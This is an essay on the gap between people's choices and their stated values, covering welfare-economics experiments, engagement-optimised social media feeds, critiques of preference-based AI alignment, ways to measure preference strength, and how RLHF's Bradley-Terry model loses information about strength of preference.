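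In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues compared real choices with later well-being. They recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much each would need to be paid to deactivate their account for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median answer was about $100. Among those who would accept less than $102, they paid a randomly chosen group to deactivate and used the rest as a comparison group.

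The people who left spent less time online and more time with friends and family, though they watched more television alone. They knew less about the news and held less polarised political views. Their self-reported well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, a small improvement, even though people had asked for a considerable sum to leave.

Some evidence suggests that the $100 was a mistake. After the experiment, the people who had left Facebook used it less than the comparison group and asked for less money to give it up again, perhaps because they had learned that they didn't need it. But four weeks away could also have weakened a habit, just as someone who gives up sugar for a month may want less of it afterwards without having been wrong to enjoy it before. The users may also have cared about keeping up with the news, even if it made them less happy.

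A third explanation is that quitting a platform by yourself is different from quitting along with everyone else. Leonardo Bursztyn and his co-authors tested this in an experiment with university students, reported in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023). They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave a platform for four weeks while others stayed, and then how much the student would pay to have everyone leave, including themselves.

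| | Average payment wanted to leave alone | Average amount offered for everyone to leave |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | $59 | $28 |
| Instagram | $47 | $10 |

An economist who saw only the first column would infer that TikTok made the average student better off by $59 a month, but the second column suggests that the average student would prefer it not to exist. Both answers can be right. If all your friends arrange their weekends on TikTok, you would miss out if you were the only one to quit, but you might still prefer that nobody used it.

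A student who complains about TikTok and opens it every day may be consistent. The complaint is about the platform's existence, while the daily use shows only that the student prefers using it to being the one person who doesn't. Before deciding whether words or choices should count more, we need to check that they are about the same options.

### Correcting choices for mistakes

When the options are the same, behavioural welfare economists try to correct the choice. In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein describe bad decisions as ones people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. They imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent. The manager can't avoid influencing customers, because every dish has to go somewhere, so Thaler and Sunstein recommend the arrangement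 that makes customers better off, as judged by the customers themselves.

Economists and philosophers sometimes call corrected preferences "laundered" or "purified". Hausman, who argued that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences, endorses a version of this correction for cost-benefit analysis. He thinks analysts should distrust willingness to pay when it reflects flaws such as inattention, inertia, excessive optimism or addiction.

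The approach is appealing because it can explain why some choices don't deserve deference without rejecting the person's own goals. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to the United Kingdom, who often look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. We can disregard that choice and still respect their goal of crossing safely, because looking the wrong way isn't evidence that they want to be hit.

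Bernheim and Rangel's own method is more cautious than *Nudge*. They describe each choice by the options available and by "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation that may affect the choice but shouldn't affect an outsider's evaluation, such as which option is the default. They then define an unambiguous ranking:

x P* y if the person never chooses y when x is available

In the mug experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, for example, the median value of a mug was $7.12 among sellers, who already owned one, and $3.12 among choosers, who didn't. Suppose Paulo would behave like the median student in both groups. Whether or not he owned the mug, he would choose it over $3 and choose $8 over it, so the method ranks the mug above $3 and below $8. If offered $5, he would keep a mug he owned but take the money if he didn't own one, so the method gives no ranking. An analyst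 could say that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to Paulo, but not which of those two values is mistaken.

Such rankings never form a circle, as long as people always choose something. Suppose a mug ranked above a pen, the pen above a notebook and the notebook above the mug. Someone offered all three would be unable to choose, because each would be available alongside something that rules it out. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other ranking settles more comparisons without overruling any of the choices it is based on.

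To decide which features are ancillary, Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if someone else made the decision. A red car stays red whoever chooses it, so its colour belongs to the option. But when Pavel decides whether to smoke a cigarette on Tuesday evening, the timing of his decision is a fact about him as the chooser, so it is ancillary. On Monday he decides not to smoke, and on Tuesday evening he changes his mind. Some people would trust Monday's choice because he isn't yet facing temptation, and others would trust Tuesday's because he can appreciate the pleasure. Bernheim and Rangel say that his choices alone can't settle this, so they would leave smoking and not smoking unranked.

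They do allow analysts to discard some choices, most clearly when there is evidence that the person processed information incorrectly. If someone chose differently after reading a description in a dark room, we can ignore that choice. They argue that the same applies when people with an addiction choose in the presence of cues, such as the sight of a drug, because repeated use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards from those cues. Even without hard evidence, analysts can treat a choice as provisionally suspect if reasonable people would agree that the circumstances made it hard to process information. A mistake is a choice made in suspect conditions that conflicts with choices made in better ones. If nearly all of a person's choices are suspect, as with advanced dementia, an analyst could use the choices of otherwise similar people instead.

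Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping only choices that fit a coherent pattern. For example, an analyst might count a spending plan that someone commits to all at once and ignore spending decisions made in stages. But any single choice is coherent by itself, and they have no general rule for how broad a pattern has to be.

Suppose Tessa sets a one-hour limit on her phone one Sunday, then overrides it to watch videos on each of the next 30 evenings. None of the above quickly settles which choice counts. Another rule is to follow whatever someone chooses most often, which would favour the videos. One objection is that there is no neutral way to count situations, and another is that a person might think most clearly in an unusual one. Unless an analyst has some other reason to discard either the Sunday choice or the evening ones, they remain in conflict.

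The method's caution is also its main limitation, because it gives the least guidance in the cases where people most want it. Discarding more choices would give more answers, but would require judging which conditions are good for choosing. Bernheim and Rangel propose that anyone who doubts such a judgement should check whether the conclusion changes when the discarded choices are put back, which makes disagreements easier to see but doesn't resolve them.

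### What a perfect reasoner would choose

Infante and colleagues argue that correcting people's mistakes often fails to reveal a hidden preference because there isn't one. They return to the cafeteria example, in which Joe takes cake if the cake is at the front and fruit if the fruit is. The manager wants to know what Joe would choose if he reasoned without error, so Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has the same tastes and feelings as Joe but unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control.

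SuperReasoner knows exactly how much Joe would enjoy the cake and how much the fruit would improve his health. But he can't work out from this how much enjoyment is worth how much health, so his reasons may not favour either dish. Like Joe, he still feels drawn to whatever is at the front. Infante and colleagues think he would violate no principle of good reasoning by following that feeling. If they are right, SuperReasoner's choice also depends on where the cake is, so he can't help the manager decide where to put it.

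If a rational person must have a fixed ranking, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would show nothing about what Joe wanted all along.

According to Infante and colleagues, behavioural economists implicitly picture a person as an "inner rational agent" inside a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. These economists use psychology to explain the distortions but assume, without explanation, that the inner agent reasons perfectly. Theories that divide the mind into a fast, automatic system and a slow, reflective one don't explain this perfect reasoning either, because the slow system may have evolved to help the fast one with difficult problems and may be unable to make decisions by itself.

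They accept that some choices are clearly mistakes. If two energy suppliers sell the same electricity and someone picks the more expensive tariff because the prices are confusing, we can safely assume that the person wanted to pay less. The road-crossing example is similar. The objection therefore allows corrections only when we know what the person was trying to do. We don't know that when someone chooses between cake and fruit, or between a quiet evening with a book and two hours of videos.

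Infante and colleagues reply to Hausman in *On the Econ within*, and acknowledge that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they criticise. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purified preferences without assuming an inner agent. It relies on structural rationality, which concerns how a person's attitudes fit together, not how the person reasons. This avoids the psychological objection, but consistency alone can't help Joe much. It would require him to stop choosing according to the display, but wouldn't determine whether he should prefer cake or fruit.

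Thoma (2021) argues that Bernheim and Rangel's framework survives the criticism if economists rethink why they defer to people's choices. Bernheim and Rangel never claim to find a hidden preference, and their framework would leave Joe's two dishes unranked. Infante and colleagues have a much stronger case against *Nudge* than against this more modest approach.

Sugden would stop trying to measure how well people's preferences are satisfied. He thinks opportunity comes before welfare, so economists should ask whether people have more options to choose from, even if their preferences are unstable. He would have the cafeteria offer both dishes and let Joe take what he likes. *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (Bernheim, 2021) responds to Sugden's criticisms and describes limitations of this alternative. One difficulty is that Joe has the same opportunities whichever dish is at the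 front, so the manager still doesn't know which to put there.

### Feeds that learn from behaviour

Companies that run social media face the manager's problem billions of times a day, because their recommender systems have to choose what to show each user. Many of these systems learn mainly from engagement, meaning clicks, likes, replies and time spent. Such a system treats Tessa's two hours of videos as evidence that she wants more of them.

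In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Smitha Milli and her co-authors compared engagement with what users say they want. In February 2023 they showed about 800 Twitter users tweets that the platform's algorithm had chosen for them, along with the most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Among political tweets, 62 percent of those the algorithm chose expressed anger and 46 percent expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52 and 38 percent of the most recent ones.

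Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but not its political tweets. So engagement was some guide to what they wanted, but a worse one for content that provokes a reaction. The researchers also ranked tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This reduced anger and hostility, but tended to leave out tweets from the other political side. A feed based on stated wishes might therefore be more pleasant but more one-sided, and users might not approve of the one-sidedness either if someone pointed it out.

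*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, models why engagement can be a misleading measure of what users want. It treats a user as having two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one forward-looking. The impulsive preferences can keep the user scrolling even when the forward-looking ones favor stopping.

Suppose Mina opens an app to read a friend's news, which is worth 10 units to her. Each further post is worth 1 unit less to her than putting the phone down. After every post, she goes on to the next one on impulse with probability p, and otherwise she stops. On average, she sees p / (1 − p) further posts.

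| Chance that impulse carries her on | Average number of posts seen | Average net value to Mina |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 9 |
| 90% | 10 | 1 |
| 95% | 20 | −9 |

A company that measures success by the number of posts seen would prefer the second feed to the first, although the second leaves Mina almost no better off than if she had never opened the app. The third feed would look even better to the company until she deleted the app. Her decision to keep or delete the app is also a choice, and probably better evidence of its value to her than how long she scrolls. But she would keep the app with the second feed, so even that decision can't show that the first would be much better for her.

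In this model, only the values of Mina's forward-looking side count. Infante and colleagues think such a model may be reasonable for a drug user who repeatedly tries and fails to quit, but they are more doubtful about applying it to everyday inconsistency. If Mina has installed three different apps to limit her scrolling, it seems fair to treat the scrolling as an impulse she wants to resist. But if she has only said in a survey that she ought to read more, it is much less clear which side of her the answer reflects.

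### When familiar methods stop agreeing

Armstrong, whose work with Mindermann showed how many different goals fit Greta's behaviour, has pointed out a more general problem. To find out what people value, we can watch what they choose, listen to what they say, notice what they regret, or imagine what they would conclude after long reflection. These methods usually agree in everyday life. Someone who dislikes a restaurant will say so, regret the meal and not go back. It is therefore easy to assume that the methods all measure the same thing.

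When circumstances change, people's choices can conflict more often with their statements and regrets. Engagement-driven feeds, which are designed to be hard to put down, caused such conflicts much more often than restaurants did. A powerful AI system could create far less familiar situations, and in some cases we would want it to, since a world without poverty would also be unfamiliar. We would then have to decide whether to trust choices, statements or regrets, without a theory of what all three were supposed to measure.

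The methods also fail in ordinary situations. Some members of the Chicago White Sox baseball team were trying to lose in 1919, and nobody expects a defendant in court to be completely honest. People usually recognise such exceptions by judgement, but would find it hard to write a rule that software could follow.

Armstrong concludes that researchers need a theory of human values before they can choose between the methods. A less ambitious response is to use several methods that fail in different ways and treat disagreement between them as a reason for caution. For example, a feed could keep recommending videos that Tessa both watches and says she likes, and ask her about those she watches but says she regrets. This seems sensible when waiting does little harm, but it works less well when a system has to act before anyone can resolve the disagreement.

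### The case against aligning AI with preferences

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values or intentions. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with values and found that 79 percent neither defined nor described values. Preferences stood in for values in 82 percent of the papers, while 9 percent based values on principles. In about 91 percent, the researchers didn't say whose values they meant.

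The sample may exaggerate how much the field relies on preferences, because Smart and colleagues drew it from papers that cited at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Pairs of annotators agreed about 86 percent of the time on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles, but only 53 percent of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick". The finding about preferences is therefore fairly reliable for this group of papers, but the finding about thin and thick values is not.

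*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. A preference is only a person's ranking of one option above another. People usually base such rankings on reasons and values, and an AI system that learns the ranking without the reasons may misjudge new options.

Two customers at a café always order oat milk. One can't digest lactose and the other objects to dairy farming. When the café starts selling lactose-free cow's milk, the first may want to try it and the second won't. Their past choices were identical, so to predict this difference a system would need to know why they made them.

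Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values have no common scale. They imagine someone deciding whether to stay in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty or move to one that offers material security but no political freedom. This person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. A reward function can't represent that, because it gives each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or ranked. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by each relevant value, weighs those evaluations against each other as far as possible, and then decides. The second stage may leave some options unranked.

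In their view, correcting preferences for ignorance or poor reasoning solves only part of the problem. If Tessa would put down her phone after learning how badly she sleeps, an assistant can reasonably act on the better-informed preference. They also suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, and giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. But better information doesn't fully explain some changes in preference. Someone who practises the violin for years may come to love music that once bored them, and someone in an oppressive household may stop wanting to leave. An assistant that served only current preferences might also have a reason to change them into ones that are easier to satisfy.

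They therefore propose aligning an AI system with standards suited to its role. For a general assistant, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant, who doesn't claim to be certain what a person wants and helps with a hard choice without pretending that one option is best. Such an assistant also lets the person's values develop without manipulating them, and may refuse to help harm others. It might tell Tessa how long she has been watching and offer to set a limit, but leave the decision to her.

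Developers already do this in one respect. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they often ask raters which of two answers is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who marks an answer as more truthful hasn't said they would rather receive it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that the ratings are evidence about a standard, although researchers usually describe them as preferences.

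### Thicker models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) makes a related proposal to describe values in more detail. It argues that preferences mix values with impulses, addictions and social pressure. Someone who puts career before relationships looks the same in the data whether the reason is ambition or fear of disappointing their parents. On a social media platform, a desire for connection can be reduced to engagement figures, then to a count of daily users, and finally to quarterly revenue, with each step losing information about what people wanted.

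They argue that laundered preferences don't solve this. To correct a preference, an analyst must decide what counts as full information and which conditions distort a choice, and can't derive either from an ordering of options. Economists who launder preferences therefore rely on a view about what is good for people, whether or not they say so. Bernheim and Rangel keep that reliance small by focusing on failures of information processing, but they don't remove it.

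Writing values in ordinary language, as some companies do in documents that guide their AI models, has a different weakness. A word like "fairness" can cover incompatible ideas, and the text may not show which one people meant or how to apply it in a new case. Edelman and colleagues instead want "thick models of value", which would record what a value consists of, what reasons support it and how it relates to other values. If someone asked an AI assistant for help with their health, a thick model might help the assistant find out that they want energy and enjoyment, not just the longest possible life.

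Edelman and colleagues say these models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples. It is also unclear whether such models would describe people's values more accurately or only in more words. One test would be to build a model from each person's stated reasons and see whether it predicts their judgements about new cases better than a model built from their choices alone.

### What a preference theorist can reply

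A defender of preferences can reject the narrow definition. Hausman treats a preference as a total comparative evaluation, one that takes account of everything the person considers relevant. On that definition, the café customer's objection to dairy farming is one of the reasons for their preferences rather than something separate from them. To tell the two customers apart, researchers can offer more varied choices, including lactose-free cow's milk.

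This is a good reply to the claim that preferences leave values out, but a less convincing reply to the claim about new options. A researcher has to think that lactose might matter before offering lactose-free milk, and there are too many possible options to test them all. Asking the customers why they order oat milk would be quicker. Their explanations could be wrong, but they would suggest which choices to test.

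The theorist can also accept that some options are hard to rank. Bernheim and Rangel's method leaves options unranked when choices conflict, and computer scientists can represent an option's value with several numbers or a range instead of a single number. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention such techniques themselves, and accept that a single number works well enough for limited tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip. These changes complicate preference models but don't require abandoning them.

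The defence is stronger when the critics have to say who decides what counts as a value. Edelman and colleagues want to separate love and responsibility from fads and addictions, using distinctions that most people would recognise. But most people have at times dismissed something a minority cared about as a fad or a vice. If Tessa says that short videos are an art form and that she watches them as others watch films, a system that classifies her viewing as compulsive would overrule both her words and her choices, while a preference theorist would at least have to take her side.

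The ideal of a good assistant raises the same problem, because people disagree about how far an assistant should go in discouraging bad habits. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that society should settle such standards collectively. That would require finding out which standards people favour, and again choosing between asking them and watching which assistants they use. A person might endorse a strict assistant in a public consultation and then switch to a more indulgent one at home.

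Still, judgements about a role can differ from personal preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a language model that could generate copyrighted stories. Most might say yes, but some of them might also think that companies should get the writers' permission first. A developer who counted only the first answer might correctly predict how much those users would use the model, but would misunderstand what they thought the company should do.

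## Measuring strength of preference without money

A single choice doesn't show how strongly someone wants something, and a payment also depends on how rich they are. People can instead show the strength of a preference by giving up a chance of something better, allocating votes from a fixed budget, putting in time or effort, or marking a point on a scale. For each of these, we need to know what else about the person makes the answer larger or smaller, as the marginal utility of money does for payments.

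### Chances instead of dollars

In the early twentieth century, economists such as Vilfredo Pareto argued that choices reveal only how a person ranks the options. Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that choices between gambles can also reveal how strongly the person prefers one option to another. John von Neumann published a simpler version of the idea in 1944, in a book with Oskar Morgenstern. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, an online textbook, works through von Neumann's method.

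Suppose Farah has injured her knee. At best she will run again, at worst she will always need a stick, and in between she will walk normally but never run. We give the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1, which is as arbitrary as using 0 and 100 for the freezing and boiling points of water. We then offer her a choice between walking normally for certain and an operation that will either let her run or leave her with a stick. She would have the operation if it worked 95 percent of the time but not if it worked 60 percent of the time, and at 80 percent she is indifferent. The expected utility of the operation is then

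0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

so walking normally also has a utility of 0.8. Getting rid of the stick is worth 0.8 to her and being able to run again a further 0.2, so the first improvement is worth four times as much as the second. That ratio would be the same whatever numbers we had chosen for the best and worst outcomes.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that the method works if and only if a person's preferences meet certain conditions. For example, the person must be able to rank any two lotteries, and the rankings must not form a circle. If Farah would refuse any chance of needing a stick, however small, no probability would make her indifferent and we would get no number.

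Farah's wealth doesn't directly affect her answer, but her attitude to risk does. Suppose she thinks getting rid of the stick would be only one and a half times as great an improvement as being able to run again, which puts walking normally at 0.6 on her scale. She might still insist on an 80 percent chance of success because she hates gambling with her health. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2005) write in *Reconciling Introspective Utility with Revealed Preference* that most economists came to accept von Neumann's scale as cardinal in the mathematical sense, but not as a measure of how good the outcomes are. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Cardinal Utility' and Risky Choice*, work out the conditions under which the scale does match strength of preference.

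Abdellaoui and colleagues try to separate the two using prospect theory, in which people give a probability p a weight, w(p), that may differ from p. If Farah treats an 80 percent chance of success as though it were 60 percent, walking normally has a utility of 0.6, which agrees with her direct judgement.

They tested this approach by measuring the utility of money in four ways. One used direct judgements of strength of preference, without any choice or risk. Another used choices between gambles designed so that probability weights would not affect the result. The other two found the guaranteed sum that people considered as good as a gamble, one using a one-third chance of the better prize and the other a two-thirds chance. When they assumed expected utility, the gambles with a two-thirds chance gave significantly different results from the other three methods. When they allowed for probability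 weights, all four agreed.

This is good evidence that attitude to risk need not distort the scale, because the experiment could detect a difference when there was one. But the experiment concerned only sums of money, which people have more practice comparing than injuries. The correction also requires an estimate of how the person weights probabilities.

### A fixed budget of votes

Quadratic voting lets people spend credits on votes for or against each proposal on a list. Casting n votes on the same proposal takes n² credits. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9, so each additional vote takes more credits than the last.

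To see why the cost rises in this way, let s be the value to a voter of one more vote on an issue, and λ the value of one more credit to spend on other issues. When she already has n votes, another costs about 2n credits. She stops buying when s = 2nλ, which gives

n = s / (2λ)

Her votes are therefore proportional to how strongly she feels about each issue, if one more vote is equally likely to change the outcome on all of them. If every vote took one credit, she would do best to use all her credits on her top issue, whether she cared about it slightly more than the others or a hundred times more.

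*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes a result by Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl. If everyone agrees on the chance that one more vote will change the outcome, the quadratic rule is the only pricing rule of its kind that makes the vote totals reflect society's overall preferences. But if voters pay with money, differences in wealth still affect the totals. Giving everyone the same budget of credits removes that effect.

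The value of a credit, λ, now replaces the marginal utility of money, and it depends on what else is on the list. Suppose Mei has 100 credits and cares equally about four local issues. The town then adds a proposal to close the hospital, and she feels 8/3 times as strongly about it as about each of the others.

| Mei's votes | Buses | Parks | Libraries | Rents | Hospital | Credits spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
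| First list | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | not listed | 100 |
| Second list | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 100 |

Both sets of votes correctly show how her concerns compare. But her votes for libraries fall from 5 to 3 even though libraries matter as much to her as before.

Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024), in *Who cares?*, tested whether quadratic votes predict what people will do for an issue. In October 2018 they asked 3,551 US adults about ten policies, including gun control, a border wall and a higher minimum wage. They randomly assigned each person to one of three methods: a scale from strong opposition to strong support, the same scale followed by a question about how important the issue was to them, or quadratic voting with 100 credits. Participants then decided how much of a possible $100 lottery prize to give to a group campaigning on guns or immigration. Four months later, 1,569 of them could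 also write to their senators about bills on abortion and the minimum wage, and could reward or punish another participant for that person's political donations.

Quadratic votes predicted the donations significantly better than the ordinary scale did. For the later tasks, the estimated relation between opinions and behaviour was at least twice as strong with quadratic voting as with the ordinary scale. Adding the question about importance to the ordinary scale strengthened the relation by at most 50%. However, the later sample was too small to show that quadratic voting was better than the scale with that question.

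The ordinary scale did worse partly because many people chose its end points. For example, most respondents strongly supported equal pay for women and men, so their ratings hardly showed who cared most. Among people who used quadratic voting, the share of women rose steadily with the number of votes for equal pay.

Quadratic voting also had drawbacks. About 6 percent of people dropped out, compared with 1 percent for the other methods, and Cavaillé and colleagues suspect that the budget was too tight for some people and too loose for others. They didn't test different lists of issues, or whether deducting the same amount from the budget for every vote would have worked as well. The benefit might therefore come from having to compare issues rather than from the quadratic rule.

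### Waiting, effort and speed

People can also show how much they want something by queuing for it, but the time they will wait also depends on what an hour is worth to them. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) cites earlier economists who observed that waiting times can act as prices if waiting is equally burdensome for everyone, which it usually isn't. *Equitable screening* (2024) models payments as a greater burden for the poor and waiting as a greater burden for the rich, and quotes evidence that richer households value their time more. Queuing may therefore understate how much rich people want something, as payments understate how much poor people want it. There are many exceptions, such as a poor nurse with two jobs and a rich retiree with free afternoons.

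When people join a waiting list instead of standing in line, the burden is the delay in receiving the good. Someone who needs a flat this month may give up sooner than someone who would like a better one, even though the first person needs it more.

Effort has a similar weakness. In the study by Cavaillé and colleagues, people with stronger opinions tended to write more to their senators, so effort tracks strength of preference to some extent. But people differ in how easily they write, and a journalist can write 300 words with less trouble than some people have with 30.

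Response speed can also indicate the strength of a preference, since people usually decide faster when they prefer one option by a wide margin. Suppose Leo takes a long time to choose lentil soup over tomato, but immediately chooses lentil over onion. We can infer that he prefers tomato to onion, even though he was never asked to choose between them.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that speed can also help reveal which option someone prefers on average when their choices vary from day to day. Suppose Leo chooses lentil over tomato on six days out of ten. He may still prefer tomato on average, if he wants lentil only 1 unit more on those six days and tomato 3 units more on the other four. His average preference would then be 0.6 units in favour of tomato, and he would tend to choose tomato quickly and lentil slowly. We can rule this out if, for every time limit,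 he chose lentil within the limit at least as often as he chose tomato. We don't need to know how his preferences vary, only that he decides faster when the difference is larger.

A lot of laboratory evidence, and some from real decisions, links response time to strength of preference. *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites studies in which journal editors took longer over borderline papers, and the time eBay sellers took to answer an offer depended on how good it was. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses response times as a sign of preference strength when training AI models.

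Liu and Netzer (2023), in *Happy Times*, looked for the same effect in an online survey of about 8,000 people. They first asked, for example, whether people were rather happy or rather unhappy, and then asked those who said "rather happy" whether they were very or moderately happy. People who then chose the more extreme answer had answered the first question faster. This difference was significant at the 1 percent level in 25 of 28 comparisons.

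The effect is far too weak to show how strongly any one person feels. In Liu and Netzer's regressions, the extremeness of the second answer accounts for only about half a percent of the variation in response times. Response times also depend on how fast people read and decide, and on interruptions such as phone calls. Liu and Netzer adjust for differences in speed by comparing each response time with how long the same person took to give their marital status, which should require little thought. This adjustment helps account for slow reading but not for interruptions.

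### Points on a scale

People can report the strength of a preference directly on a rating scale, so researchers don't have to infer it from behaviour. Wealth doesn't limit what people can answer, but they use the numbers differently, so one person's 70 out of 100 may mean the same as another's 80.

Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, measured differences in how people use rating scales. They used calibration questions, such as how dark a circle is, which should have the same true answer for everyone. About 3,350 online workers answered 18 of these questions on a scale from 0 to 100 and also rated their own well-being. Those who gave higher numbers on the calibration questions tended to rate their well-being higher too.

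Two numbers describe most of how a person uses a rating scale. A "shifter" moves all their answers up or down, and a "stretcher" spreads them out or squeezes them together. Suppose most people rate three circles at 20, 50 and 80, but Gita rates them at 40, 55 and 70. She halves the usual number and adds 30. If she rates her satisfaction with life at 70, the equivalent on the usual scale is (70 − 30) / 0.5 = 80.

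This calculation is too noisy to correct one person's answer when there are only a few calibration questions, so Benjamin and colleagues correct averages and other statistics for groups. The correction hardly changed their estimates of how life satisfaction differs between demographic groups, but it changed several estimates for anxiety. The variance of well-being across people fell by more than half once they removed both random error and differences in how people use the scale.

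They estimate that habits common to all topics explain about three fifths of the differences in how people use rating scales. Questions about circles can't correct for the rest, such as a reluctance to call one's own life excellent. Researchers can instead ask people to rate the lives of imaginary characters, but respondents may fill in missing details from their own experience and so rate different lives.

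Even if everyone used a scale identically, its steps might not be equal. Suppose everyone in one town rates their life at 6 out of 10, while half the people in another answer 3 and half answer 8. The first town has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if the distance from 6 to 8 is twice as large as it looks, each 8 should count as 10, and the second town's average rises to 6.5. Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang showed in 2019 that such adjustments could reverse almost any finding based on these scales.

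Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, measured how unequal the steps are by asking people in the United States and the United Kingdom to arrange the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, spaced as they had understood them when rating their lives. The average was about 0.17, on a measure where 0 means equal steps and 1 means that a single step covers the whole range. Kaiser and Lepinteur then reanalysed 73 published papers on well-being. Plausible departures from equal steps could reverse the direction of about 25 percent of the results, compared with about 60 percent if the steps could be any size.

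The effects of unemployment and income on well-being usually kept their direction, but their relative sizes could change a lot. We can therefore be fairly confident that losing a job makes people less satisfied, but much less confident about how much extra income would make up for it. This is a serious problem for measuring strength of preference with ratings, because strength of preference depends on relative sizes.

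### Comparing two people

Farah's 0.8 compares two parts of her own recovery, and Mei's 8 votes compare the hospital with her other concerns. We need a further assumption to say that one person wants something more than another does. Narens and Luce (1983) quote the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons, who saw no way to compare the amount of feeling in one mind with that in another.

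Hausman defends the zero-one rule, which sets everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0, as the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. As *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons* explains, he thinks comparison is possible only if each person's scale has a top and a bottom, because otherwise every option would be infinitely far from both ends. But he considers the rule unfair, and takes this as a reason to deny that welfare consists in satisfying preferences. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his demand for fair comparisons could undermine other plausible accounts of what is good for people.

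Another proposal, which goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth, is to count the smallest differences a person can notice. Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa develop it in *Weighted utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the market*. They argue that noticeable differences can make comparisons between people meaningful, but don't claim that anyone should base policy on them.

These two rules can rank the same gains differently. Suppose a clinic has one free place, which would move Farah from 0.8 to 1 on her scale or Otto from 0.5 to 0.6 on his. The zero-one rule favours Farah, who gains twice as much. But if Farah can distinguish 10 equal steps between her worst and best outcomes and Otto can distinguish 50, she gains 2 steps and he gains 5, so counting steps favours Otto.

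Supporters of quadratic voting have a political reason for treating people's scales as equal. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* says equal budgets give everyone equal power to direct the group's attention. If everyone uses all 100 credits, the squares of each person's votes add up to 100, so nobody can register more concern in total than anybody else. Equal budgets seem a fair way to share power, but they can't show that a desperate person cares more than someone who is mildly interested in everything.

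Corrections to rating scales assume that people who rate circles the same way also mean the same thing by the "highest level possible" of happiness. Income weights assume that everyone gets utility from money the same way.

The economist John Harsanyi compared two people by imagining being each of them, with that person's tastes as well as circumstances. To choose between Farah and Otto, the clinic's staff would ask which would be the greater improvement, running again as Farah or having a slightly better hand as Otto. The staff's own tastes shouldn't affect the answer, but a keen runner and a pianist among them might still disagree.

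## How strength of preference is lost when AI is trained on comparisons

Gambles, vote budgets and calibration questions take time to explain, so developers of AI models mostly ask raters only which of two answers is better. But training involves trade-offs. A change that improves a model's medical advice may make its spelling worse, and a list of winning answers doesn't show which matters more. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers how strong a preference is from how often one answer beats another.

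### From wins to scores

The usual method relies on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that a rater's choice between answers A and B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Rearranging the formula gives a score difference of ln(P / (1 − P)). If raters choose A half the time, the scores are equal. If they choose it 73 percent of the time, A's score is higher by 1, and at 99 percent it is higher by 4.6. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) calls r the utility of an object and e^r its strength. "Strength" here means the ability to win comparisons, not how much anyone cares about the result.

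*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes how RLHF uses the formula. Developers train a reward model, a second AI model that scores any answer, so that its scores make the raters' choices as probable as possible. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula but trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

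The formula works well if raters disagree or hesitate mainly when little is at stake. But Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that raters would nearly always choose an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and correct medical advice over dangerous advice. Both improvements win almost every comparison, so the formula treats them as equally important.

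How often raters choose the better answer depends on how easily they can recognize it, which can also hide important differences. If half of the raters miss a subtle error in a drug dose and choose at random, the correct answer wins only 75 percent of the time. The formula then gives correcting the dose much less weight than fixing an obvious typo.

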